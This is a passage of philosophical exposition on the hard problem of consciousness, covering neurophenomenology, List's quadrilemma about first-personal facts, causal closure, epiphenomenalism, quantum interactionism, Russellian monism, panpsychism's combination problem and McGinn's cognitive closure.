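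Love is right that researchers have found no way around reports. Even in medicine, he notes, no measurement can prove or disprove that someone is in pain. But a public method can still provide evidence about something private. A nurse who asks a patient where it hurts, and sees her wince when he presses there, has good evidence that she is in pain. Love infers a limit on what scientists can study from the methods they use, so his argument has the same weakness as the one that infers a subjective fact from a subjective way of knowing. His substitution test doesn't help, because it assumes that consciousness is like the meaning of life in the relevant way. He has a better case for saying that science can't *explain* why brain activity comes with experience, but he needs something like Chalmers's argument about structure and dynamics to make it.

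### Training people to describe experience

*Neurophenomenology*, which the biologist Francisco Varela proposed in the 1990s, aims to improve people's reports of their experience. People learn to observe and describe their experience carefully, using methods from Husserl's philosophy, and researchers compare the descriptions with recordings of brain activity. Chalmers sees a need for this, since most people can easily say whether there is something red in the middle of their view but have trouble describing the finer detail. Experiences outside their attention are especially hard to describe, because attending to them may change them.

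Training can also make reports worse if people learn to find what their teachers expect. Nineteenth-century psychologists tried to build a science on introspection but failed when rival schools couldn't agree on what introspection revealed. Researchers now have better ways of checking reports against behaviour and brain activity. Chalmers thinks they need only a better description of experience, not a perfect one.

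Trained observers could tell the blind woman things that other sighted people overlook, such as how red changes when they stop attending to it. She could also train herself to describe sounds and textures with the same care, which might give her better comparisons. But the observers would still have to put what they noticed into words or numbers, and training wouldn't give her an experience to attach to the word "red". Chalmers notes that researchers lack a good notation for experience and suggests geometry might provide one. A geometrical notation would record structure, so neurophenomenology could supply much of the detail that objective phenomenology needs.

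### Does experience come before physics?

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century, rejected the assumption that the scientific picture comes first and experience must fit into it. The contemporary philosopher Dan Zahavi defends a similar position. According to DeBrota and List's (2026) summary of the idea in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, people start from experience and arrive at what they call objective facts by setting aside whatever changes from one person's perspective to another's. If so, we should expect physics to leave experience out.

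Phenomenologists do more than report their own feelings. Poellner (2007), in *Consciousness in the World*, says that their central concern is the structure of what experience is like. For example, someone who looks at a cup sees only its near side, but she experiences it as having a far side that she could walk round to see. Janus (2021), in *Does phenomenology consist merely in introspection*, an online discussion of Dennett and Zahavi, quotes the claim that anyone with the right training can correct descriptions of these structures.

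The blind woman knows something similar from touch, since her hand covers only part of the cup at a time. A phenomenologist could also tell her that a red wall looks the same colour all over even where a shadow darkens it, just as a table feels equally hard all over even where she presses harder. She would learn what seeing red has in common with experiences she already has, but not what is distinctive about red. Most phenomenologists would probably agree that she would have to see it to learn that.

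Husserl's account of how people arrive at physics is plausible, but it doesn't show that the physical world depends on experience. Astronomers learn about stars through telescopes, and the stars don't depend on the telescopes. Schrödinger was willing to doubt even this independence. He compared a world without minds to a play in an empty theatre, and asked whether such a world could be said to have existed. Denying that the world exists independently of minds would make the gap disappear, but it is hard to reconcile with the very good evidence that the Earth is much older than anything that could see it.

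*Husserl and Nagel on subjectivity and the limits of physical objectivity* (Ratcliffe, 2002) presents Nagel as a critic of both phenomenology and physicalism. He thinks that phenomenologists turn everything objective into something subjective and that physicalists do the reverse. He considers both views, even physicalism, kinds of idealism because they limit what exists to what one human way of understanding can capture.

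### Points of view in a world without a centre

Nagel instead proposes widening the idea of objectivity. In the 1979 lecture, he describes how people reached the physical conception of objectivity in three steps. First, they realised that things cause perceptions by acting on the body. They then noticed that these things also affect other objects and would exist even if nobody perceived them, so they needn't resemble the perceptions. Finally, they tried to describe things without mentioning how they look, feel or sound to anyone. Nagel thinks this approach works very well for matter but is a mistake for the mind.

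Another method starts from people's understanding that others have minds. They think of their own point of view as one among many, just as they can think of "here" as one place in a space with no centre. They can also apply the idea of experience to animals whose experiences they can't imagine. Nagel developed this approach in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and a review of the book in The New York Review of Books calls the result "mental objectivity". A description of this kind could include a woman who sees red, a blind woman who doesn't, and a bat with experiences unlike either of theirs.

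The blind woman would understand this description and could accept all of it. She would learn from it that experiences of red exist and who has them, but only part of what they are like. Nagel thinks any such description must be incomplete, however intelligent the person who gives it. This doesn't alarm him, because he sees no reason to assume that people can understand everything real from a detached standpoint.

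It may be unfair to expect anyone to achieve a view from nowhere. McGinn argues in *Concepts of the Physical World* that every concept bears the marks of the minds that formed it, including the mathematical concepts of physics. If he is right, physics doesn't provide a view from nowhere either, though it can still be objective in less demanding ways, since people can test it, communicate it and use it to make predictions. But Nagel's argument about the bat survives, because it requires only that some descriptions depend less than others on a particular kind of creature. Physicists can describe light in terms that depend very little on human eyes without losing anything they wanted to know about light, but nobody has yet described the look of red in this way.

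Even a perfect description of every point of view might also omit which one is the reader's own. The woman looking at the red circle could read all of it and still have to work out which person in it was her.

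## Are there facts that hold only from one person's point of view?

Anna is looking at the red circle, while Tom has his eyes shut. "Anna is seeing red" is true no matter who thinks it. Anna would normally think "I am seeing red", which is true when she thinks it but would be false if Tom did.

This difference can affect what people do. Suppose Anna has hit her head and forgotten her name. She reads on a hospital notice that Anna is due for a scan at three and believes it, but stays in her seat. When she remembers that she is Anna, she gets up. Most analytic philosophers would say that she now thinks in a new way about a fact she already knew. A few would say that she has discovered a further, first-personal fact that holds only from her point of view. In *Tense and reality*, Fine (2005) asks whether reality itself is first-personal, or whether people only describe an impersonal reality from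 a first-person point of view.

Christian List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, a preprint later published in The Philosophical Quarterly, distinguishes the two kinds of fact by whether they change with the point of view:

| Statement | From Anna's point of view | From Tom's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna is seeing red" | true | true |
| "I am seeing red" | true | false |
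| "From Anna's point of view, it is true to say 'I am seeing red'" | true | true |

Only the second statement expresses a first-personal fact, if there are such facts. The third contains the word "I", but only in a quotation, and Tom can accept it as readily as Anna can.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know every third-personal truth about their world. One lives on mountain A and the other on mountain B, but neither knows which of them he is. *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (List, 2023) uses such cases to argue that third-personal facts don't settle first-personal ones. Physical facts are third-personal, so if some facts about experience are first-personal, the physical facts don't settle everything and physicalism is false. The premise that needs most defence is that first-personal facts exist.

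### Four claims that cannot all be true

Accepting first-personal facts leads to a problem, which List calls a quadrilemma. It consists of four claims that each look plausible:

- **First-person realism:** every conscious subject has some first-personal facts.
- **Non-solipsism:** more than one conscious subject is real.
- **Non-fragmentation:** all the facts in any one world can hold together.
- **One world:** reality consists of a single world.

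Anna and Tom are enough to show the conflict:

1. By non-solipsism, Anna and Tom are both real conscious subjects.
2. By first-person realism, each has first-personal facts. Anna's include the fact that I am seeing red, and Tom's include the fact that I am not seeing red.
3. By one world, both facts belong to the same world.
4. By non-fragmentation, the two facts can hold together. But they can't, because there is no point of view from which I am both seeing red and not seeing red.

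A natural objection is that the facts don't conflict, because "I" refers to Anna in one case and to Tom in the other. List replies that this substitutes third-personal facts (Anna is seeing red and Tom is not) for the first-personal ones. The third-personal facts are compatible, but a first-person realist thinks they are different from the first-personal facts. Anyone who accepts the objection has therefore rejected the first claim.

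Let *w* stand for all the third-personal facts, (*w*, Anna) for the world from Anna's point of view, and (*w*, Tom) for the world from Tom's. "Anna is seeing red" holds at both pairs. "I am seeing red" holds only at (*w*, Anna), and "I am not seeing red" holds only at (*w*, Tom), so the two never hold at the same pair.

Kit Fine published an earlier form of the argument in 2005, mainly about time. "I am standing" may be true now and false in an hour, so a similar conflict arises for anyone who thinks reality contains facts about what is happening *now*. According to *Fragmentalism and Tensed Truths*, one of Fine's four principles is absolutism, the view that what reality consists of is not relative to a time. DeBrota and List point out that Fine assumed there is one world, while List, in his quadrilemma, assumed that first-personal facts hold absolutely. Questioning both assumptions gives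 five ways to resolve the conflict: denying first-personal facts, or keeping them and giving up one of the other four claims.

### The price of keeping first-personal facts

The simplest way to keep facts that hold only from one person's point of view is to accept solipsism. Caspar Hare defends a version in which other creatures are in pain in the sense that they function like someone in pain, but only his own experiences are "present". Hare admits it is strange that creatures lived and died for millions of years without any present experiences, which began only when someone with no unusual physical or psychological features was born. Someone else could adopt the same theory with himself at the centre, and neither he nor Hare could give the other a reason to switch. Giovanni Merlo suggests a milder view, on which his own point of view is privileged, but only from that point of view. This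 is easier to believe, but it is hard to see how it differs from the ordinary thought that each person has direct access only to her own experience.

Fragmentalism gives up non-fragmentation instead. *On Fine's fragmentalism* (Lipman, 2015) defines it as the view that reality is divided into fragments, with incompatible facts in different fragments. Anna's facts are compatible with one another, and so are Tom's, but the two sets are incompatible. Fine recommends this view to people who accept first-personal facts, though he doesn't say that he accepts them himself.

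Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, shows how the incompatibility arises. He thinks that when Anna sees the circle, it appears red from her standpoint and also simply appears red. He compares this with time. A sunflower may be straight on Monday, but while it is straight, it is also simply straight. Two further principles then lead to a contradiction. The first is that whatever holds from any standpoint also simply holds. The second is that if something doesn't hold from a standpoint, its negation does. The circle doesn't appear red from Tom's standpoint, so by the second principle it is a fact from his standpoint that it doesn't appear red. By the first principle, the circle then both appears red and doesn't.

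Someone could drop the second principle and say that Tom's standpoint merely lacks the red appearance. The world would then be coherent and would contain every appearance that anyone has. But Anna couldn't tell from a list of these appearances which were hers, even if it noted whose standpoint each belonged to, and first-person realists wanted to include that kind of fact. Fragmentalists who keep both principles have to say that two facts can each hold without holding together. The drawback is a change to logic, since we normally assume that any two truths can be joined by "and" to make a third.

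List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. In List (2022), *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, (*w*, Anna) and (*w*, Tom) are two real worlds that share all their third-personal facts but differ in their first-personal ones. Each is coherent and present to only one subject. When a baby becomes conscious, there is a new subjective world. List thinks Anna can't look directly into Tom's experience because it belongs to a world that isn't present to her. He also thinks subjective worlds help explain phenomenal unity, because experiences belong together when they hold in the same subjective world. The explanation of unity achieves little unless we have an independent way to count subjective worlds. To know whether a split-brain patient has one such world or two, we would first have to know whether her experience is unified.

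The last option is that first-personal facts hold only relative to a subject. Some statements are clearly incomplete until we say what they are relative to. DeBrota and List give the example "carbon dioxide contains more oxygen atoms", which is true relative to carbon monoxide but not relative to carbon trioxide. Similarly, "I am seeing red" could hold relative to Anna and fail relative to Tom. This avoids the contradiction while keeping one coherent world. But DeBrota and List object that these relative facts are third-personal, like the last row of the table, so Anna could know all of them and still not know which person she is. Fine also objects that if the facts are relative to a self that is not one of the things in the world, it is "barely intelligible" what that self could be.

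The objection about the complete list also seems to apply to List's own theory. "There are many subjective worlds, each present to one subject" is true from every point of view, and Anna can't learn from it which world is hers. List can answer that the missing fact holds within her world, even though no general statement of the theory could express it. But defenders of relative facts could give a very similar answer, that the fact holds relative to her and a general list can't express it. If so, it is unclear what the extra worlds add.

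DeBrota and List see a parallel in quantum mechanics. On certain assumptions, treating measurement results as real facts also conflicts with there being a single coherent world of non-relative facts. They don't claim that either puzzle explains the other.

### Why dualism does not escape

Dualism does not imply that there are first-personal facts, even though dualists think that physics leaves experience out. If Anna has a non-physical experience of red, that is another third-personal fact, as true for Tom as for Anna. Anna could not work out which person she is from a complete list of everyone's physical and non-physical properties. Adding souls to the list would not help, because we could then ask which soul is hers.

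List therefore thinks that physicalists and ordinary dualists share an objectivist assumption. They disagree about which properties the world contains, but both describe a single coherent world as an outside observer would, from what Nagel calls the view from nowhere. List considers it a strength of his argument that it challenges both views. A physicalist could instead conclude that if even a complete account of everyone's experiences would leave out the supposed fact, its absence is not a special failing of physics.

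### Does a map without a "you are here" mark leave anything out?

The mainstream reply is that there are no first-personal facts to leave out. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. When Anna says "I am seeing red", she states the fact that Anna is seeing red at that time. Using "I" changes how she represents that fact but doesn't add another one.

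A printed map of a city may show every street and still be no use to a visitor who doesn't know where she is. A "you are here" sticker would help her, but it wouldn't add a place the map had left out, because "here" isn't an extra location in the city. A map meant for all visitors couldn't include the sticker, because its correct position differs from reader to reader.

This explains why Anna stays in her seat at the hospital. Her thoughts about "Anna" don't make her legs move until she connects them with the thoughts that control her own body. A robot could fail in the same way if it stored an instruction under its serial number but had no record of which serial number was its own. Lewis's gods also can't connect their complete knowledge with themselves. None of these cases requires an additional fact about the world.

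The reply also casts doubt on one of List's arguments that first-personal facts are irreducible. He says that when we move from one person's point of view to another's, the first-personal facts change while the third-personal ones stay the same, so first-personal facts don't supervene on third-personal ones. But supervenience fails only if two ways the world could be differ in their first-personal facts and match in their third-personal ones. If we look from a circle on the left half of a screen to a square on the right, no pixel changes, yet the shapes still supervene on the pixels. Moving from Anna's point of view to Tom's looks much the same. We have turned to another part of the same world, and this part differs physically too, since Tom's eyes are shut.

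List replies that such an account leaves out the world as each of us finds it. To make this point, Merlo imagines writing a book called *The World As I Found It*. He thinks it would be incomplete unless it gave him a role that no one else has. But Tom's book would give that role to Tom, and a reader could accept both books as accurate accounts of how things are for their writers. First-person realists will say that this reader has again turned first-personal facts into third-personal ones. They are right, but they need to show that doing so leaves something out.

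Lipman offers a reason to think there are such facts. He accepts Nagel's claim that nobody can fully understand an experience without representing what it is like, which means taking up the standpoint of someone who has it. To understand the experience of seeing a red circle, we would then have to represent the circle as simply appearing red, rather than as appearing red to someone. Lipman finds it odd that understanding would require this if there were no such fact. By comparison, there is no fact that Lucy is simply taller, only that she is taller than someone, and we can understand heights without thinking otherwise.

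Physicalists can answer that understanding an experience in this way requires a phenomenal concept, not an extra fact. In *Consciousness, Subjective Facts, and Physicalism*, Van Gulick argues that facts which are subjective in Nagel's sense are compatible with physicalism, and that his own version of physicalism predicts them. Lipman's argument therefore depends on the disputed question of whether phenomenal concepts can explain what Mary learns, so it isn't an independent reason to accept first-personal facts.

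### Is the problem about experience or about the word "I"?

The derivation also works without any mention of experience. If Anna is in Munich and Tom is in Paris, "I am in Munich" is true from her point of view but not from his. If such facts are of a special first-personal kind, the same four claims conflict. Two mobile phones that each show their own position as a dot on the same map also put the dot in different places, yet nobody concludes that the phones occupy separate realities.

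List agrees that "I am in Munich" is not by itself a fact about experience. But he thinks that such a fact can hold outright only if someone actually occupies that point of view, and he regards consciousness as an especially rich case of indexicality. On this view the phones are not a counterexample, because neither has a point of view from which anything is the case. His position is consistent, but it assumes that indexical facts need a subject, which defenders of the mainstream reply deny.

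Chalmers accepts that there may be a basic indexical fact about who one is, but considers it very "thin" compared with the facts about experience. In the 1996 passage that List cites, he notes that someone like Mary could know exactly where she was in the physical world without knowing any more about what red looks like. If zombies are possible, a being could also have the problem with "I" without having any experience. Anna's zombie duplicate, for example, could forget its name, read the notice and stay in its seat until it worked out that it was Anna.

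For this reason List includes in a point of view everything needed to determine what the subject experiences, not just a dot marking the subject's place on a map. That makes his theory a theory of experience, but it also brings back the earlier dispute. If Anna's brain and surroundings determine what she experiences, as physicalists believe, then the third-personal facts and a dot marking Anna are enough to determine her point of view, and only the thin fact that Chalmers describes is left. If they don't, physicalism already has a problem, which comes from the experience of red rather than from the word "I".

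## What could be added to physics to account for experience?

If physics leaves out what red looks like, a complete account of someone seeing a red circle would have to add something to physics. Dualists add experiences, along with laws that connect them to brains. Russellian monists add an inner nature that matter has besides the properties physicists measure. A few philosophers think what is missing is an ordinary property of the brain that people are unable to conceive of. *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch, 2023) cites a survey in which 32% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism.

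### What is left for experience to do?

The main obstacle is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This allows for events with no cause, and the decay of a particular atom may be one. If activity in the viewer's nerves and muscles is enough to make her point at the red circle, a non-physical experience of red seems unnecessary as a cause.

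A non-physical cause could respect the conservation of energy if it only passed on energy it had received, so conservation doesn't establish closure, though people often appeal to it. Mørch thinks physiology provides better evidence, because researchers have found no sign of non-physical forces in nerves or muscles. They haven't traced every step from a retina to a pointing finger, so closure is a generalisation from the large body of physiology they have examined.

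Someone who thinks that experience is not physical has four main ways to respond:

| View | Are physical causes enough for the pointing? | What does the experience of red do? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionist dualism | No | It helps to move her arm |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes | It has no physical effects |
| Overdetermination | Yes | It would also have been enough to move her arm |
| Russellian monism | Yes, as far as physics describes causes | It is what some of those causes are in themselves |

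Few people defend overdetermination. A man shot in the head and the heart at the same moment has two sufficient causes of death, but such coincidences are rare. On this view, whenever anyone acts on an experience, the experience and a brain state are each sufficient to cause the action. The view leaves unexplained why the effects of experiences always match those of brain states.

### Laws linking brains to experiences

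Chalmers suggested in 1995 that scientists should treat experience as basic, much as physicists treat charge. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so they accepted charge as basic and looked for the laws that govern it. Psychophysical laws would similarly connect physical processes with experiences without deriving experience from physics.

David Chalmers proposed that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information a brain uses to control behaviour. If red looks more like orange than like green to someone, her brain should also treat red and orange as more alike. He also proposed that systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Otherwise, he argued, a surgeon could install a silicon copy of part of a person's visual cortex, with a switch between the copy and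 the original, and a circle she was looking at could flip between red and blue without her noticing, which he found implausible. More speculatively, he suggested a basic law that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect.

Nobody can yet use these principles to calculate that a given brain state comes with the experience of seeing red. Even a complete set of laws would leave some link between brain states and experiences as a basic fact with no further explanation, and dualists accept this.

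In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) object that if the physical world is causally closed, Chalmers's laws leave experience unable to influence it. They think this contradicts people's ability to reflect on their own experiences.

### Could experience have no physical effects?

Epiphenomenalists accept that experience has no physical effects. They think a viewer's brain activity causes both her experience of red and the movement of her arm as she points. If her wish to point is also non-physical, it doesn't move her arm either. Jerry Fodor wrote that if wanting didn't cause reaching, it would be "the end of the world". Epiphenomenalists reply that a conclusion can be unwelcome and still true. They can also fairly answer the objection that natural selection wouldn't preserve a useless feature, since such a feature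 can evolve as a by-product of a useful one.

A more serious difficulty for epiphenomenalism is explaining what people say about experience. It implies that the viewer's experience plays no part in her saying "red looks like this", and that experience played no part in the writing of books that defend epiphenomenalism. The debunking argument is most effective here because we normally think a belief is justified only if what it is about has somehow influenced it.

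Chalmers answers that a thought about one's own experience can contain the experience, so the experience doesn't need to cause the thought. This is a reasonable account of what the viewer thinks while she is looking at the circle. It works less well for what she thinks a minute later, when she has looked away and remembers how red the circle was. The earlier experience is over, so it can't be part of her present thought, and on this view it left no trace in her brain.

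An epiphenomenalist can add that her memory is still reliable, because the brain activity that left the memory also produced the experience. Jackson gave a similar answer using his example of two newspapers, but later decided that experiences with no effects couldn't give people evidence of such a link. The position is consistent, but it gives people much weaker grounds for their beliefs about past experiences than they think they have.

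Epiphenomenalism also seems to make the fit between feelings and behaviour a coincidence. Mørch reports the reply that interactionists and physicalists also have to assume particular links between brain states and experiences. If so, all three views share this problem.

### Could experience change what the brain does?

Interactionists keep the ordinary belief that the experience of seeing red helps cause the viewer to point. In the seventeenth century, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a non-physical mind could move a body. The usual reply, based on Hume, is that nobody really understands how one physical thing moves another either. It is harder to answer the objection that interactionism conflicts with causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

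Many interactionists look to quantum mechanics for a way for experience to affect the physical world. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, and the theory gives only the probability that a measurement will find it in each one. On some interpretations, measurement makes the superposition collapse into a single state. Perhaps experience influences which state that is.

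One difficulty is that chance at the level of particles usually averages out. If each of a billion particles has a 20% chance of being in a certain region, very nearly 20% of them will be there, and a neuron's firing normally depends on such averages. Some researchers think the brain amplifies individual quantum events, but the evidence is disputed.

Even with amplification, experience couldn't make an action more likely without changing the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. Suppose a quantum event in the viewer's brain determines whether she points, and quantum mechanics gives each result a 50% chance. If her experience raises the chance of pointing to 90%, then over many trials the results will contradict quantum mechanics. If the chance stays at 50%, her experience hasn't made pointing any more likely.

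David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen avoid this conflict in a 2022 proposal that consciousness resists superposition, so a superposed brain state that involves experience soon collapses, with the usual probabilities. Mørch notes that experience would then cause the collapse without favouring any result. That is less influence than most interactionists want. The proposal also implies that the viewer could briefly be in a superposition of seeing red and seeing green, and it is hard to imagine what that would be like. An earlier version ruled out such states entirely, but it implied that consciousness could never change.

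### What matter is, apart from what it does

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, starts from a gap in physics unrelated to brains. Physicists describe charge and mass only by how particles behave. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of, so a bottle top can replace a lost one. Russellian monists think matter must also have a nature of its own, which physicists' equations don't describe.

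They add that people know their own experience by its nature as well as by its effects, and that they know nothing else this way. The hidden nature of matter may be a very simple kind of experience, a view called panpsychism. Or it may be something that isn't itself experience but makes up experience when arranged in the right way, a view called panprotopsychism. When the viewer sees red, a neuroscientist can describe which cells fire and what effects they have. On either view, the viewer's experience is what some of that activity is in itself.

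This fits the knowledge argument, because Mary's black-and-white lessons covered only structure and dynamics. She could know about every event in the brain of someone seeing red without knowing the inner nature of those events. When she leaves her room and sees a tomato, she learns something about that nature.

It also suggests a way to accept causal closure. Mørch distinguishes a narrow reading of the principle, on which every physical effect has a cause with only physical properties, from a broad reading, on which it has a sufficient cause whose structure is entirely physical. Physiological experiments support only the broad reading, because they show which events lead to which, not what those events are in themselves. The viewer's arm therefore moves because of a complete chain of physical causes that includes her experience.

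One may still wonder whether the *redness* of the experience matters, since her arm would move in the same way if something with a different nature played the same role in her brain. A Russellian monist can reply that the experience is like the chips in a chess computer, which needs them even though other chips would work just as well. On this view, experience has a real role, but a smaller one than most people assume when they say that she pointed because the circle looked red.

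Some philosophers of physics deny that physical structure needs an underlying inner nature. Mørch's main reply is that a world of pure structure would be no different from a mathematical object. Her opponents can say that physical relations, unlike mathematical ones, are causal. If matter doesn't need an inner nature, experience again becomes something the physical world could do without, much as it is for epiphenomenalists.

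Many people find panpsychism too strange to take seriously. Its supporters usually claim that the particles in a table have experiences, but not that the table itself does. They then have to explain why a brain, which is also made of particles, has experiences as a whole.

### Twelve people and one sentence

William James raised this difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined giving each of twelve people one word of a twelve-word sentence and having them stand together, each thinking of their word as hard as they can. He concluded that "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence". Similarly, if one person thought of red, another of green, another of a circle and another of a square, together they would have every feature of the viewer's scene, but nobody would see a red circle. The four people are like the four separate detectors, except that each person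 has an experience of their own.

Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides the combination problem into problems about subjects, qualities and structure. The problem about subjects is how small subjects could combine into a larger one. It seems conceivable that all the particles in the viewer's brain could have their tiny experiences without any further subject seeing the scene. Panpsychists who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable can't easily dismiss a similar argument against their own view.

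Physicists need only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge, so there should be only a few basic qualities of experience. It is unclear how these could produce red, the smell of coffee and the feeling of an itch. Familiar mixtures don't help much to explain this because, as Chalmers points out, a single surface that is somewhat red and somewhat white is pink, but a red surface and a separate white one don't make anything pink.

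If the viewer's experience is the inner nature of her brain activity, we would expect it to have the same structure as that activity. But she sees an evenly red circle beside a square, while her brain is a mass of cells arranged quite differently. Chalmers considers this mismatch one of the more powerful objections to the view.

### Can small experiences combine?

Philip Goff suggests that a special relation, *phenomenal bonding*, joins small experiences into a larger one. The natural candidate for this relation is being experienced together. Goff fits it into physics by proposing that it is the hidden nature of some physical relation, such as being a certain distance apart. But everything in space is some distance from everything else, so the whole universe might form one subject. If bonding instead makes a separate subject of each linked pair, there are far too many subjects, and perhaps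 none of them is the viewer.

Panpsychists therefore have a binding problem of their own. They need a relation that joins the experiences involved in seeing the circle, the square and the background but doesn't extend to the chair she is sitting on. Chalmers knows of no basic physical relation that does this. Integrated information might have roughly the right limits, but it isn't basic, so panpsychists would still have to explain how more basic relations constitute bonding.

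Others propose that small subjects fuse and cease to exist separately. The particles in the viewer's brain don't seem to disappear when she sees something, but entangled quantum particles offer a possible comparison, since physicists can describe them fully only as a single system. However, most physicists think the brain is too warm and wet to sustain large-scale entanglement for long enough.

Gambini and Pullin also turn to quantum mechanics, arguing that the problem about qualities depends on assumptions from classical physics, because the number of possible states grows exponentially when quantum systems combine. Ten particles with two basic states each have 1,024 basic joint states, and twenty have more than a million. This could supply enough variety, but it doesn't explain why any of those states feels like red. It also requires the brain to use quantum states in ways that nobody has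 shown it does.

Panqualityists do not need to explain how subjects combine, because they suppose that particles have qualities, such as redness, that nobody experiences. Sam Coleman, who defends this view, explains awareness of these qualities by their function in the brain. But we can still ask why that function should come with any experience, which is the hard problem again.

In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs argues that experiences belonging to different subjects can still form a unified whole, because each one indicates the others. He compares this to seeing a cup as having a far side, even though that side is hidden. This helps describe how the parts of a scene are unified for someone who sees all of it, but it is less clear why tiny experiences that indicate one another should add up to such a person.

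Chalmers's preferred reply to the problem about structure is that experience follows the pattern of information in the brain rather than the arrangement of its cells. Information about the scene has roughly the right structure, but the same brain activity contains many other patterns. A panpsychist has to explain why experience follows this one, whereas a dualist can simply propose a law linking the two.

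Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* that other theories also have to explain phenomenal unity, and that people may not know some key facts about how experiences combine. She is right that the problem isn't unique to panpsychists, but it is more damaging for them because they hoped to show how human experience *consists* of something simpler. They could add laws by which tiny experiences produce a new, larger one, but that brings back the dualist's difficulty of explaining what the larger experience does.

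### Could the answer be beyond us?

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, holds that experience has a complete and unmysterious natural explanation, but that human minds can't grasp it. He thinks some natural property of the brain, which he labels P, accounts for consciousness. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

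McGinn considers whether introspection or the study of the brain could reveal P, the property that explains experience. The viewer could examine her experience of red as carefully as she liked and still not learn how it depends on her brain. A neuroscientist could examine her brain, but we perceive things as laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property would make the link with experience intelligible. Scientists can also infer things they can't perceive, such as molecules, but he replies that they infer only what they need to explain their observations. His argument here also relies on causal closure. He holds that physical observations have purely physical explanations, so studying the brain will never require anyone to infer experience or P.

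McGinn adds that a general theory would have to cover bats. To understand how a bat's brain produces its experiences, people would need a concept of those experiences, which he thinks they can't form. Greater intelligence wouldn't help as long as people still built their concepts from perception and introspection. He was no more hopeful in 2000, when he called the link between mind and brain "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel", according to Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*.

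In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that McGinn confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to feel that one understands it. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to make accurate predictions even if nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. A correct theory of consciousness might be just as baffling, yet people could still find it. This is a good answer to McGinn's appeals to how miraculous the link seems, but it doesn't fully answer his argument about inference, which concerns whether people could form the concept of P at all.

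A different weakness of that argument is that researchers can combine observations of the brain with what people know and report about their own experiences, and look for whatever best explains both. McGinn allows that people can recognise an intelligible connection between things they know through different faculties. He could reply that the combined evidence would produce only correlations, or laws like Chalmers's, and never an explanation of why they hold. That may be true, but his separate arguments about introspection and perception don't establish it.
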